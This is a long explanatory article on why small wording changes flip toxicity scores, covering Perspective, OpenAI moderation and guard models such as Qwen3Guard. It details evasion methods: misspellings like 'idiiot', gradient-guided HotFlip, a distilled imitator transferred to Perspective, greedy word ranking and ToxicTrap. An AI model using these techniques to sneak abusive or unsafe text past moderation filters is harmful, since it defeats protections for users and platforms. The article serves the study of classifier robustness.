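# Small wording changes that flip text toxicity scores, and how adversarial testing finds them

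## What a toxicity score is and what counts as an edge case

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how rude, abusive or hateful a text is. News sites, forums and developers of AI products use these scores to help decide what to publish, what to hold back and what to show to a human moderator. Two sentences that a person would judge alike sometimes get very different scores, so a small change of wording can let an insult through the filter or get a harmless remark blocked. Adversarial testing means deliberately looking for such pairs.

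An early test of this kind took place in February 2017, the day after Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a demonstration website for Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity. Four electrical engineers at the University of Washington entered the site's own sample phrases with small changes. They doubled a letter, swapped two letters, put a dot inside a word or spaced its letters out. One phrase, about climate change, ended "If you think differently you're an idiot" and scored 84%. Misspelling "idiot" as "idiiot" lowered the score to 20%. Their paper, *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017), lists nine such phrases, on climate change, Brexit and the US election. The changes lowered the scores from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%.

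They also tried the opposite kind of edit and put "not" in front of the insults. The negated phrases still scored between 65% and 84%. Reversing what a phrase meant therefore moved its score by 6 to 15 points, while misspelling a word, which left the meaning alone, moved it by 62 to 84. A misspelling that lowered the score of one phrase was also likely to lower the score of another phrase with the same word in it, so a determined user could build up a dictionary of altered words and stop experimenting. (Hosseini and colleagues call this "transfer". In most later work, transfer means that an edit found on one model also fools a different model.)

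The nine phrases prove that such failures existed but don't show how common they were, because the engineers kept trying alterations until one worked and reported no success rate. They noted that Perspective was somewhat robust to random misspellings and gave most misspelled or random words a score of 34%. Jigsaw did not dispute the result. In Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017), the project's manager, CJ Adams, welcomed the study and agreed that the system would only detect patterns similar to toxicity it had seen before.

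### From a text to a score, and from a score to a decision

A classifier first cuts the text into words or fragments of words and turns each into a list of numbers. It combines these numbers using weights, the values that it learned in training, and arrives at a single unbounded number, the logit. A fixed formula then squeezes the logit z into a score s between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives about 0.95, and a logit of −3 gives about 0.05. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so a change in the logit that moves a score near 0.5 a lot will barely move one near 0 or 1.

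The meaning of a toxicity score depends on what the developer trained the model to predict. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, and it paid people to apply that definition to millions of comments. According to ModsysML's *Google*, a page that reproduces Perspective's developer notes, three to ten raters tagged each comment, and the training label was the share who called it toxic, so six raters out of ten made a label of 0.6. The score therefore predicts the share of raters who would call a comment toxic. In a GitHub thread, a user quotes a similar explanation from Perspective's documentation, in which a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that eight in ten people would perceive the comment as toxic.

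To act on toxicity scores, an operator picks a threshold at which to treat a text as toxic. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes how this worked in Talk, a comment system for publishers with a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment exceeded the threshold, the software warned the author and offered a chance to rewrite it. If the revised comment fell below the threshold, it was posted as normal; if not, it went to a moderator. This design helps people who lose their temper, but it also lets anyone who wants to insult people test one rewording against the threshold.

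Thresholds vary with the use. The notes that ModsysML reproduces suggest that a platform with few moderators might hold only comments scoring 0.9 or above, while a publisher with a large team might focus on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is unsure. They also advise against fully automated moderation, because a model will always make some mistakes. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for its own service, similarly tells developers to treat scores as signals for their policy and not as an automatic decision to block.

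### Why a score does not measure severity

A toxicity score predicts how many people will object to a text, not how strongly they will object, so 0.9 and 0.6 do not mean "very toxic" and "fairly toxic". Ten out of ten raters may agree that a playground insult is rude but disagree about a veiled threat, even though the threat is much more serious. When Perspective opened in 2017, MIT Technology Review's *It’s Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet’s Toxic-Comment Detector* (2017) reported a score of 94% for "I f***ing love this" and 24% for a call for race war. Some of that gap was error, since most people would surely object to the second, but even a perfect prediction of how many people object would not have ranked texts by harm.

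Several developers treat severity as separate from the probability that text is unsafe. Google's *Safety settings*, the documentation for the filters on its Gemini models, explains that "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might find "The robot slashed me up" more severe. These filters block content based on probability. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a version that gives probability and severity separate scores. Perspective had a separate "severe toxicity" model. Discourse, which makes forum software, noted that the standard model would flag a friendly sentence containing a swear word at its default setting, but the severe model would not.

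In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 4,000 prompts and chatbot replies into five tiers of severity, then applied a strict, a moderate and a loose rule about which tiers count as unsafe. If the probability a model assigns to "unsafe" tracked severity, an operator could move from the strict rule to the loose one by raising the threshold. But the F1 score of Qwen3Guard, a model trained to judge safety, fell on prompts from 83.0 under the strict rule to 67.1 under the loose one, even though the researchers had used separate data to choose the best threshold for each rule. F1 combines the share of unsafe texts that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and 100 is perfect. Part of the fall is probably due to how F1 is calculated, because it tends to drop when unsafe texts are rarer, and half the prompts count as unsafe under the strict rule but only a quarter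 under the loose one.

The comparison within the loose rule is cleaner. There FlexGuard, the model the team trained on graded severity, reached 78.3. It must have helped that the same severity rubric shaped both FlexGuard's training scores and the test. Still, the result fits the simpler point that training a model to separate safe from unsafe texts does little to teach it how bad the unsafe ones are.

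### Four kinds of system and two kinds of access

Research on unstable scores covers four kinds of system. One is the fine-tuned classifier, which a developer makes by taking a language model already trained on a large body of general text and training it further on labelled comments. Detoxify is an open example, and an answer in a GitHub thread suggests 0.7 as a starting threshold for it.

Commercial moderation services run a classifier on the provider's own computers and send back the result. Examples include Perspective, which will go out of service at the end of 2026 according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint. OpenAI's endpoint returns an overall flag and, for each of thirteen categories such as harassment and hate, a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies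 built on the scores may need recalibration. A pair of sentences that a tester found last year may therefore get different scores today.

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or a reply is safe. LlamaGuard3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are examples. Such a model answers in words, "safe" or "unsafe", but behind each possible answer stands a logit, and Ding and colleagues turn the two logits into a score:

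p(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

Dividing top and bottom by e^(z_unsafe) gives the earlier formula, with the difference between the two logits in place of z. A guard model can therefore have a score and a threshold, like an ordinary classifier.

The last kind is a general language model, such as GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, that an operator prompts with a written policy and asks for a verdict. Often the model returns only a verdict and no score, so an edit flips the result when it changes the verdict, not when it moves a score across a threshold. These models also usually generate text with some randomness, so the same text can get different verdicts on different runs. A tester therefore has to run both versions of a sentence repeatedly before attributing a changed verdict to the edit.

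How a tester can probe any of these systems depends on access. With white-box access, the tester sees the model's weights and its gradients, which measure how the output would shift if each number inside the model shifted slightly. Gradients show which words affect the output most, so the search for an edit can start with those words. With black-box access, the tester sees only outputs and has to learn by trial and error. Hosseini and colleagues had black-box access, so they could only submit phrases and read the scores. An author using Talk had less access, since the warning showed only that the comment had exceeded the threshold. Testers can run white-box tests on open classifiers and open guard models, but in practice they can run only black-box tests on commercial services and on general models hosted on a company's servers.

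### What makes an error an edge case

Every classifier makes mistakes, which developers usually report as an average. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports results from September 2024 tests of 0.832 for harassment and 0.637 for threatening harassment, where 1 means the model ranks every offending text above every harmless one. Such averages help in choosing between products, but they cannot show whether a classifier treats two nearly identical texts the same way, because the test set may not contain any such pairs.

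An edge case is an input on which a classifier errs although it scores close variants correctly. Three conditions have to hold.

A text counts as an edge case only if it is in scope, meaning the developer built the classifier to handle it. OpenAI's harassment category covers only text, so an image sent without text scores 0 whatever it depicts, which is a limit of the product and not an edge case. Perspective's models scored each comment without the surrounding conversation, so a remark that was cruel only as a reply to the previous comment was also out of scope.

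The edit must also be label-preserving, meaning that people would give the text the same label before and after the change. This is a looser requirement than preserving meaning, since two harmless sentences about different things share a label. It is also hard to check, because people disagree about what is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* asked 17,280 participants to rate 20 comments each to study how their interpretations differ. If readers disagree about either version, the pair is weak evidence that the classifier made a mistake. Hosseini and colleagues relied on their own reading, which is reasonable for a misspelling like "idiiot" but would be less so for a subtle paraphrase.

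Finally, the score must cross the threshold. A wording change that achieves this is a flip. For example, swapping two letters of "stupid" in "It's stupid and wrong" lowers the score from 89% to 17%. At a threshold of 0.5, this is an under-flagging flip, because the toxic text now passes. The classifier can also over-flag, marking harmless text as toxic. In an example from Jigsaw's slides, a naively trained model scored "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82. The sentence is equally harmless without "Gay and Lesbian", so if the model passes the shorter version, the two sentences form an over-flagging flip.

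The negated insults belong in neither group. "You're an idiot" and "you're not an idiot" should get different labels, so the score should change, but in 2017 it fell too little, from 0.84 to 0.73. The negated phrase is therefore wrongly flagged at a threshold of 0.5, though it would have correctly passed at Talk's default of 0.8.

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that the model errs while people's judgement of it stays the same. A commenter who types "idiiot" by accident has produced the same edge case, but not an adversarial example. Hosseini and colleagues defined adversarial examples more narrowly, as altered texts that keep their abusive language but score significantly lower. That definition leaves out over-flagging and does not mention a threshold.

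Whether an edit causes a flip depends on the threshold as well as on how much the score changes. With a threshold of 0.5, an edit that takes a text from 0.95 to 0.60 is not a flip, because the operator treats both versions as toxic. An edit that takes a text from 0.52 to 0.48 is a flip, although the score barely moves. In logits, the first edit shifts the score by about 2.5 and the second by 0.16, a sixteenth as much. If the threshold is 0.7, the first edit is a flip and the second is not.

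Two common measures also depend on the threshold. The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs for which a tester found an edit that makes the model misclassify the text. The label flip rate is the share of original texts for which at least one paraphrase crosses the threshold. Both rates tend to be higher when many of the texts start close to the threshold, because a small change in score is enough to cross it. A flip rate is therefore more informative when reported with the starting scores. The 2017 phrases are few, but they are strong examples because each began at 79% or higher and ended at 20% or lower, so each flips at any threshold between those two values.

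## Why nearly identical sentences can score far apart

To explain flips, researchers have to show why a barely noticeable change can move the logit a long way, or why many texts lie close to the threshold. Some proposed explanations concern how a classifier splits up text or which words it relies on, and others concern the labels it learned from.

### Misspellings break familiar words into fragments

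A tokeniser splits text for a classifier into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenisers give a common word its own token and build rarer words out of pieces. BERT is a language model that developers often fine-tune into classifiers. Its tokeniser finds the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of an unknown word, then does the same with the rest. In an example from *Noisy Text Data* (2020), it splits "communicates" into "communicate" and "s".

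Splitting a word into pieces does little harm when the pieces still carry its meaning. But a misspelled insult is more likely to break into pieces that also appear in many harmless words, so the model has learned little about toxicity from them.

An invented classifier shows what this does to a score. Suppose it starts from a fixed value of −2.0, called the bias, and adds a weight for each word: +0.3 for "you" and +3.7 for "idiot". For "you idiot", the logit is

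−2.0 + 0.3 + 3.7 = 2.0, which gives a score of 0.88.

Now suppose someone misspells "idiot", and the fragments are worth only +0.3 in total:

−2.0 + 0.3 + 0.3 = −1.4, which gives a score of 0.20.

The misspelling lowered the logit by 3.4. With more insults and a starting logit of 6, the same loss would have lowered the comment's score only from 0.998 to 0.93. If tokenisation is the cause, one typo should therefore sharply lower the score of a short comment with a single insult, but usually leave a long string of abuse with a high score.

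Real classifiers adjust each word's contribution based on the words around it, rather than simply adding up words. But the size of the effect is realistic, since misspelling "idiot" as "idiiot" in 2017 lowered Perspective's logit by about 3.0.

If this explanation is right, common misspellings should also do less damage than rare ones. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a tokeniser built from web text where "teh" is common is likely to give that typo its own token. A model can then learn what "teh" means, as it would with any other word.

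Some of the evidence comes from *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026), which measured how well nine models could judge whether two sentences had similar meanings after random characters were replaced or random words were dropped. Performance fell roughly exponentially. The share a model kept was e^(−kε), where ε is the fraction of characters or words affected. Across the nine models, k ranged from 1.41 to 1.57 for dropped words and from 5.68 to 8.70 for replaced characters. At a noise level of 10%, the models would therefore keep about 86% of their performance with dropped words, but only 42% to 57% with replaced characters.

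Tao and colleagues attribute the gap to tokenisation because, at the same noise level, character changes disturbed the token sequence four to ten times as much as dropping words did. Part of that difference comes from how they set up the comparison. Changing one character in ten damages about 40% of five-letter words, while dropping one word in ten affects only 10% of words.

Their comparisons between models are better evidence. Models that shared a tokeniser reacted more similarly to character noise than models with different tokenisers did, and a model that read single characters stayed robust to it. However, when both changes disturbed the tokens equally, removing an important word changed a sentence's representation more than respelling one did, so broken tokens explain only part of the effect.

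Altıntaş and colleagues isolated the tokeniser more carefully. They trained fourteen language models with the same architecture, starting weights and training data, changing only the tokeniser. They asked the models easy questions in five languages, along with versions that native speakers had altered in realistic ways. Two unusual tokenisers, including one that splits text into single bytes, made models substantially more robust than the standard kind. All fourteen models trained on the same number of tokens, so the byte-level model, whose tokens are short, had seen much less text than some of the others. But all the models, including the byte-level one, struggled with unusual Unicode formatting.

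The older paper *CharacterBERT* (2020) also supports this mechanism. It compared BERT with a version that builds each word from its characters, on a test of medical reasoning. Both models got worse when 40% of the words in the test had typos, but the character-based model's lead grew from less than 1 F1 point on clean text to about 5 points. None of these experiments measured toxicity scores, so they don't show how many toxicity flips the mechanism causes.

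### Words that come to stand for toxicity

A second explanation is that classifiers learn shortcuts. If a word appears often in toxic training comments, the model may treat it as a sign of toxicity, even in a harmless sentence. This could explain why a correctly spelled sentence about a gay and lesbian film festival scored 0.82, which tokenisation cannot explain.

Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw studied this in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), using 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early models trained on these comments gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The researchers counted how often each of 51 identity terms appeared in the comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

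Bayes' rule turns these frequencies into the share of comments containing a word that were toxic:

P(toxic | word) = P(word | toxic) × P(toxic) / P(word)

In a test set drawn from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic, and the training data may have had the same rate.

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Implied share of comments with the word that were toxic |
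|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The percentages for the rarer words are rough because each is based on only a few dozen comments. Still, guessing "toxic" from the word "gay" alone would be right more often than not. An additive classifier that set its weights from these frequencies would give "gay" about +2.5, roughly two-thirds of the +3.7 that the invented classifier gave "idiot".

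Dixon and colleagues then tested whether the imbalance was the cause. They added to the training data 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the overrepresented terms and were almost certainly not toxic (of 1,000 they checked, 99.5% were harmless). Because toxic comments tend to be short, they also balanced the additions by length. As a control, they trained other models with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead. They trained each version ten times and tested it on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic. They made these sentences by putting different identity terms into templates such as "I am a ⟨identity⟩ person, ask me anything".

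To measure bias, they added up how far the false alarm rate for each term differed from the overall rate. The total was 74.1 for the original models, 77.7 for the control and 52.9 for the balanced models. Balancing the words reduced this unevenness by 29%, while adding more text alone did not help. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. Since changing the word frequencies changed the errors, this is good evidence that the frequencies caused some of them. But most of the unevenness remained, and the templates were much simpler than real comments. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues later introduced a large test set of real online comments, and measures of bias that do not depend on a threshold, in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019).

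OpenAI had the same problem with a classifier it used for moderation in 2022. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes models that sometimes treated "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples with that phrase were hateful or otherwise undesired. The "#" symbol also raised hate scores, probably because many of the hateful examples came from short tweets. Early versions classified the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful with high confidence.

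Markov and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by removing tokens one at a time from training texts that the model flagged, for as long as the prediction stayed above 0.8. This cut the texts from an average of 722 characters to 16. They judged that about 97% of the remaining key tokens really were unsafe, so the model was usually relying on sensible words. Still, the result shows how little text can keep a score high. The other 706 characters were not necessarily irrelevant, since other parts of the text might also have been enough on their own. But if a score does depend on a couple of words, editing those words is an obvious way to flip it.

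When a classifier relies on shortcuts, small wording changes can flip its score in either direction. Adding a harmless identity term can push a text over the toxicity threshold, and replacing a familiar insult with a less familiar one can let a toxic text pass, even if every word is spelled correctly.

### Many small contributions can add up

A more mathematical explanation starts from the numbers that represent a text inside the model. Call them x₁ to xₙ, and call the logit's gradients, or its sensitivity to each number, g₁ to gₙ. For a small edit, the change in the logit z is approximately

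Δz ≈ g₁Δx₁ + g₂Δx₂ + … + gₙΔxₙ

and the change in the score s is approximately

Δs ≈ s(1 − s)Δz

The factor s(1 − s) is the steepness of the score curve at score s. It is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but less than 0.05 at 0.95.

An edit can have a large effect without making a large change anywhere, because many small effects can add up. Suppose a model represents a word with 1,000 numbers, every gradient is either 0.1 or −0.1, and an edit changes every number by 0.02. Each change then raises or lowers the logit by only 0.002. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out and the logit typically moves by about 0.06. If they all move the logit in the same direction, it moves by 2.0, enough to take a score from 0.88 to 0.50.

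*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for a simplified classification problem. The problem provides d weak clues, each of which leans only about 1/√d towards the right answer. An ordinary classifier becomes very accurate by combining them, but changing each input by roughly 1/√d is enough to fool it. With 10,000 clues, those changes are on the order of 0.01.

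Text is harder to manipulate in this way than an image. A tester can adjust a pixel's brightness slightly, but in text they have to replace a whole letter or word, which changes all the numbers for that token, often by a lot. The approximation is unreliable for such jumps, so a tester who uses gradients to choose a word still has to run the model to see the actual score.

*Adv-BERT* (2020) tested the effect of typos on a BERT model that classified short texts as positive or negative. The model's accuracy was 92.9% on clean text and 86.1% with one typo in a randomly chosen word. A typo in the word with the largest gradient reduced accuracy to 69.0%, while a typo in the word with the smallest gradient left it at 91.7%. The same kind of error can therefore be almost harmless or very damaging, depending on which word it affects. With seven typos, however, random placement did slightly more damage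 than choosing the words with the largest gradients, reducing accuracy to 51.6% compared with 53.0%.

Because of local sensitivity, a deliberate search should find many flips that random typos miss. A classifier can therefore look stable when tested with random noise and still be easy to fool.

### Disputed labels and models that disagree

Sometimes the problem starts with the training labels rather than with the model. Perspective's labels came from only three to ten raters per comment, so chance affected them. If half of all readers would object to a comment, the label from ten random raters will typically miss the true value by about 0.16 (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 10). Two equally offensive comments could easily get labels of 0.4 and 0.6. With three raters, the typical error is 0.29. The labels are much less noisy for a comment that 95% of readers would object to, so unstable labels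 should be concentrated in the middle of the scale.

Better instructions can reduce disagreement but not remove it. Markov and colleagues met regularly with their annotators to settle ambiguous cases, but still describe the boundaries between their categories as inherently subjective. When Ding and colleagues gave a language model a detailed rubric, the labels it proposed matched the human annotators' for only 69.9% of the prompts and 63.2% of the chatbot replies.

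Where a classifier draws the line through these uncertain cases can depend on chance. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the same toxicity model 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights of the model's last layer and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions whose error rate was close enough to that of a published model. These versions were about equally good overall, but for 34.2% of the test texts, at least two of them gave opposite labels. In a second experiment with a different model and training set, they kept 16 of 20 versions and found conflicting labels for 23.9% of the texts.

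These percentages make disagreement between versions look more common than it is. A text counts as contested even if 34 versions agree and one does not, so adding versions can only raise the figure. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of texts in the first experiment and 6.9% in the second. A typical contested text in the first experiment split the 35 versions about 30 to 5. The test sets were also designed to be difficult. The published model was right on 83.4% of texts in one set but only 58.1% in another, so ordinary comments would probably cause less disagreement.

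Gomez and colleagues also checked whether the models were just reproducing disagreements among people. The models' verdicts did conflict more often on texts that had divided the annotators, even though the training labels didn't show which texts those were. But the verdicts also conflicted on some texts that every annotator had labelled the same way. Disputed labels therefore account for part of the inconsistency, and chance in training adds more. This extra inconsistency varied by subject. In the first experiment, about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people got conflicting verdicts, compared with about 30% of misogynist or misandrist texts.

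The experiment did not involve editing any texts, so it is only indirect evidence about flips. If a different random seed can change the verdict on a comment, a small change of wording may well do so too. An edit that flips the verdict of one version of the model may also fail on another, equally accurate version. Because the study compared verdicts and not scores, it cannot show whether the contested texts scored close to the threshold or whether some versions scored them far on the wrong side of it.

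### The tension between ignoring typos and noticing "not"

Classifiers can't simply be trained to ignore small edits, because some small edits change how people judge a sentence. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A sensitivity error happens when an edit changes the model's classification but not people's judgement, as with "idiiot". An invariance error happens when an edit changes people's judgement but not the model's classification, as with the negated insults that Perspective still flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

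To protect a model against small edits, a developer first has to decide what counts as small. Setting a limit on the number of changed words can fail. For example, adding "not" to "You're an idiot" changes one word and should change the label, but "You are an idiiot" changes two words and should keep the same label. A model trained to ignore changes of up to two words will also ignore "not", while a limit low enough to exclude "not" will also exclude the misspelled insult.

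A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure that always matches people's judgement is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. This is because anyone with such a measure could label any new text correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

The researchers demonstrated the problem with images of handwritten digits. One model had been proven to classify at least 87% of test images correctly, even if someone changed the brightness of each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers made changes within this limit that often turned one digit into another. They then had people label the altered images. The model's answers matched these labels on only 63% of the 100 images altered by a program and 12% of the 50 altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes of this size never turn one digit into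 another.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the same tension in text, mainly in models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They attacked BERT models with synonyms, which should usually leave the answer unchanged, and with antonyms, which should usually change it. An antonym attack succeeds when the model keeps its original answer. They compared ordinary training with three other methods. SAFER randomly swaps in synonyms during training, A2T is another form of adversarial training, and their own method also trains the model to separate sentences from their antonym versions.

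| Training method | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks | Accuracy on unaltered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 84.0% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 83.8% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 84.4% |
| Balanced training (triplet version) | 25.7% | 34.3% | 84.7% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonym attacks but made the model worse at noticing antonyms, as the theory predicts. Its accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the damage. However, A2T greatly reduced successful synonym attacks without making antonym attacks more successful, and balanced training reduced both. Training on harmless edits alone can therefore cause this trade-off, but a developer can reduce both kinds of error at once when the starting model is far from perfect.

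It is less clear how much this matters for toxicity. Chen and colleagues also tried Wikipedia comments, changing the labels by adding or removing toxic words. They omitted the task from their results because adding toxic words succeeded as an attack almost 100% of the time, leaving no interesting trade-off to measure.

### Which explanations compete and which combine

Tokenisation and shortcuts often work together. In the invented example, the misspelling lowers the score so much because nearly all the evidence of toxicity sits in one word. If the classifier had spread the same +3.7 across several words, misspelling one of them would have lowered the score much less. However, the two explanations lead to different predictions about correctly spelled text. A model that reads single characters should cope better with "idiiot", but it has no such advantage when someone replaces "idiot" with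 a rarer insult.

Local sensitivity is compatible with both explanations, because the gradient formula measures how much an edit changes the score but doesn't explain why. For example, a large gradient on "idiot" might come from a shortcut. It is still unclear whether scores usually depend on a few words or on thousands of tiny contributions. OpenAI's token-removal results suggest a few words, at least for that classifier in 2022, and measurements inside other models could test this more directly.

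Disagreement among raters is a rival explanation, because it implies that some apparent flips are not clear errors. A comment whose score barely crosses the threshold may have divided the raters. Researchers can test this with paraphrases by checking whether flips are concentrated near the threshold. But disagreement cannot explain why doubling a letter in "idiot" makes a high score drop sharply, because the misspelling gives readers no reason to change their minds about the insult.

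The tension between sensitivity and invariance explains why repairs can backfire, so a test of a repaired classifier has to include both edits that should change the score and edits that should not. The tension does not explain why any particular typo flips a score.

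## Experiments that search automatically for a flipping edit

A typo in a randomly chosen word usually does little, so researchers have written programs that search for the words where a typo can flip the score. Most of these programs start from a toxic text that the classifier catches and try to make it pass, so they measure under-flagging.

### The search problem

Call the original text x, the edited text x′, the classifier's score s and the threshold t. The program tries to

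minimise d(x, x′) subject to s(x′) < t and sim(x, x′) ≥ m

Here d counts the changed words or characters, sim measures how similar the two texts are, and m is the lowest similarity the tester accepts. To look for over-flagging, the tester starts from a harmless text and requires s(x′) ≥ t instead.

No program can try every edit. A 20-word comment with 20 possible substitutes for each word has 21^20 versions, or about 3 × 10^26. Practical methods test only some of them and usually stop at the first edit that flips the score, which may not be the smallest.

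In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) divide such a search into four parts. The goal is the result that ends the search, such as a score below 0.5. The transformations are the edits the program may try, such as swapping two letters or replacing a word with a synonym. The constraints rule out edits that alter the text too much. The search method determines which word to change first and how many alternatives to keep.

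The constraints are the weak point because they stand in for human readers. People can't review thousands of versions of a sentence, so the program usually compares the original and edited texts with an encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and accepts an edit if the two lists are close enough. No such measure matches human judgement perfectly, so some accepted edits will change the label people would give the text.

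### Gradient-guided search and a faster imitation

With white-box access, a program can use gradients to estimate the effect of many edits at once. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018, does this for single characters. As Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) explain in *White-to-Black*, it starts from the model's loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Raising the loss on a toxic comment lowers its toxicity score. Replacing character a with character b at position i changes the loss by approximately

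ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂xᵢᵇ − ∂L/∂xᵢᵃ

The two terms are the gradients for having b or a at that position. Running the model once forwards and once backwards gives all of these gradients. With an alphabet of 96 characters, the program can therefore estimate the effects of all 4,750 possible single-character replacements in a 50-character comment from those two runs. It makes the most promising replacement and repeats the process. A version called beam search keeps several promising texts at each step, because the best first change doesn't always lead to the best pair of changes.

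Because these estimates can be wrong, Gil and colleagues also built a slower variant, HotFlip+, that uses gradients only to shortlist replacements and then runs the model on many of them.

They tested these methods on a toxicity classifier they had trained on Wikipedia comments. For 85% of the toxic comments, HotFlip+ needed an average of 1.7 character replacements to change the classification, while random replacements took 24.6. The classifier took individual characters as input, which may help a model handle random typos but did not protect this one against a deliberate search.

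The other 15% of comments mostly contained repeated profanities and were much harder to flip. The overall averages imply that HotFlip+ needed about 12 replacements for each, which is consistent with the earlier calculation for long strings of abuse.

HotFlip starts from scratch on every comment and needs gradients, which commercial services don't reveal. Gil and colleagues dealt with both problems by training a second network to imitate HotFlip, a technique called distillation. They ran HotFlip on toxic comments from the training data until their classifier's toxicity score fell below 0.15, recording the text, the position of the change and the new character at each step. They then trained the second network on about 46,000 to 64,000 of these records, depending on the version, to predict the next change directly from the text. The best version needed an average of 5.05 replacements, compared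 with 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam of ten, but was 19 to 39 times faster than standard HotFlip searches.

The team then tried this imitator on Perspective. It edited 136 toxic comments until the team's own classifier scored them below 0.5, which took an average of 5.0 replacements per comment. The average Perspective score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments no longer scored above 0.7, the team's threshold for toxicity. In a mild example from another version of the imitator, changing two letters of "sucks" in a complaint about an article lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.22.

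This experiment measured transfer, because the imitator had no access to Perspective scores while editing. A search with access to the scores would probably have flipped more than 42% of the comments. But the average score ended only just below 0.7, so fewer comments would have passed at a threshold of 0.5.

Gil and colleagues also checked whether people still found the edited comments toxic. They showed a mixture of toxic, harmless and edited comments to five annotators, none of whom saw both versions of the same comment. The annotators called 89.8% of the original toxic comments toxic and 87.6% of the edited ones. Replacing characters therefore made little difference to people's judgments, although this check used a different version of the imitator from the one that edited the 136 comments.

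### Ranking words by trial and error

A tester with black-box access can run a greedy word-ranking search. The search replaces each word in turn with a meaningless placeholder and ranks the words by how far the score falls. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it tries a list of substitutes, keeps the best one, and moves to the next word if the score is still too high.

An invented example is the comment "That [A] is a [B]", where A and B are mild insults with three permitted substitutes each, and the threshold is 0.5.

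| Query | Text sent to the classifier | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original comment | 0.88 |
| 2 | "That" hidden | 0.87 |
| 3 | [A] hidden | 0.69 |
| 4 | "is" hidden | 0.88 |
| 5 | "a" hidden | 0.87 |
| 6 | [B] hidden | 0.35 |
| 7–9 | Three substitutes for [B] | 0.86, 0.79, 0.71 |
| 10–12 | Best substitute for [B], with three substitutes for [A] | 0.67, 0.57, 0.45 |

Hiding [B] lowers the score most, so the program starts there. Its best substitute lowers the score to 0.71, which isn't enough, so the program keeps that change and turns to [A]. It finds a flip on the twelfth query. If the operator had allowed only nine queries, the same search would have counted as a failure.

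The search used half of its queries to score the original comment and rank its words, and that share grows with the length of the comment. Ranking the words with gradients would take less computation, because a single calculation covers every word.

### ToxicTrap

Bespalov and colleagues at Amazon built a family of such searches, called ToxicTrap, and tested it on three classifiers. Two used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and were trained on a large set of comments released by Jigsaw. One labeled each comment toxic or benign, and the other gave several labels at once. The third was a BERT model that sorted tweets into benign, offensive and hateful.

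For a classifier that picks one label, the goal is simple: the verdict must change from any toxic class to "benign". Classifiers with several labels are harder to fool, because a comment that stops counting as an insult may still count as obscene. ToxicTrap therefore requires the score for "benign" to rise above 0.5 and the scores for all five toxic labels (obscene, identity attack, insult, threat and sexually explicit) to fall below 0.5. To measure progress towards this, the program adds up

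G = s_benign + (1 − s₁) + (1 − s₂) + … + (1 − s₅)

where s₁ to s₅ are the scores for the toxic labels. Suppose a comment scores 0.05 for benign, 0.90 for insult, 0.80 for obscene and 0.05 for the other three labels. Then G is 3.2 out of a possible 6. An edit that lowers the insult score to 0.30 raises G to 3.8. The comment is still obscene, so the search has not succeeded, but the program can tell that the edit helped and build on it.

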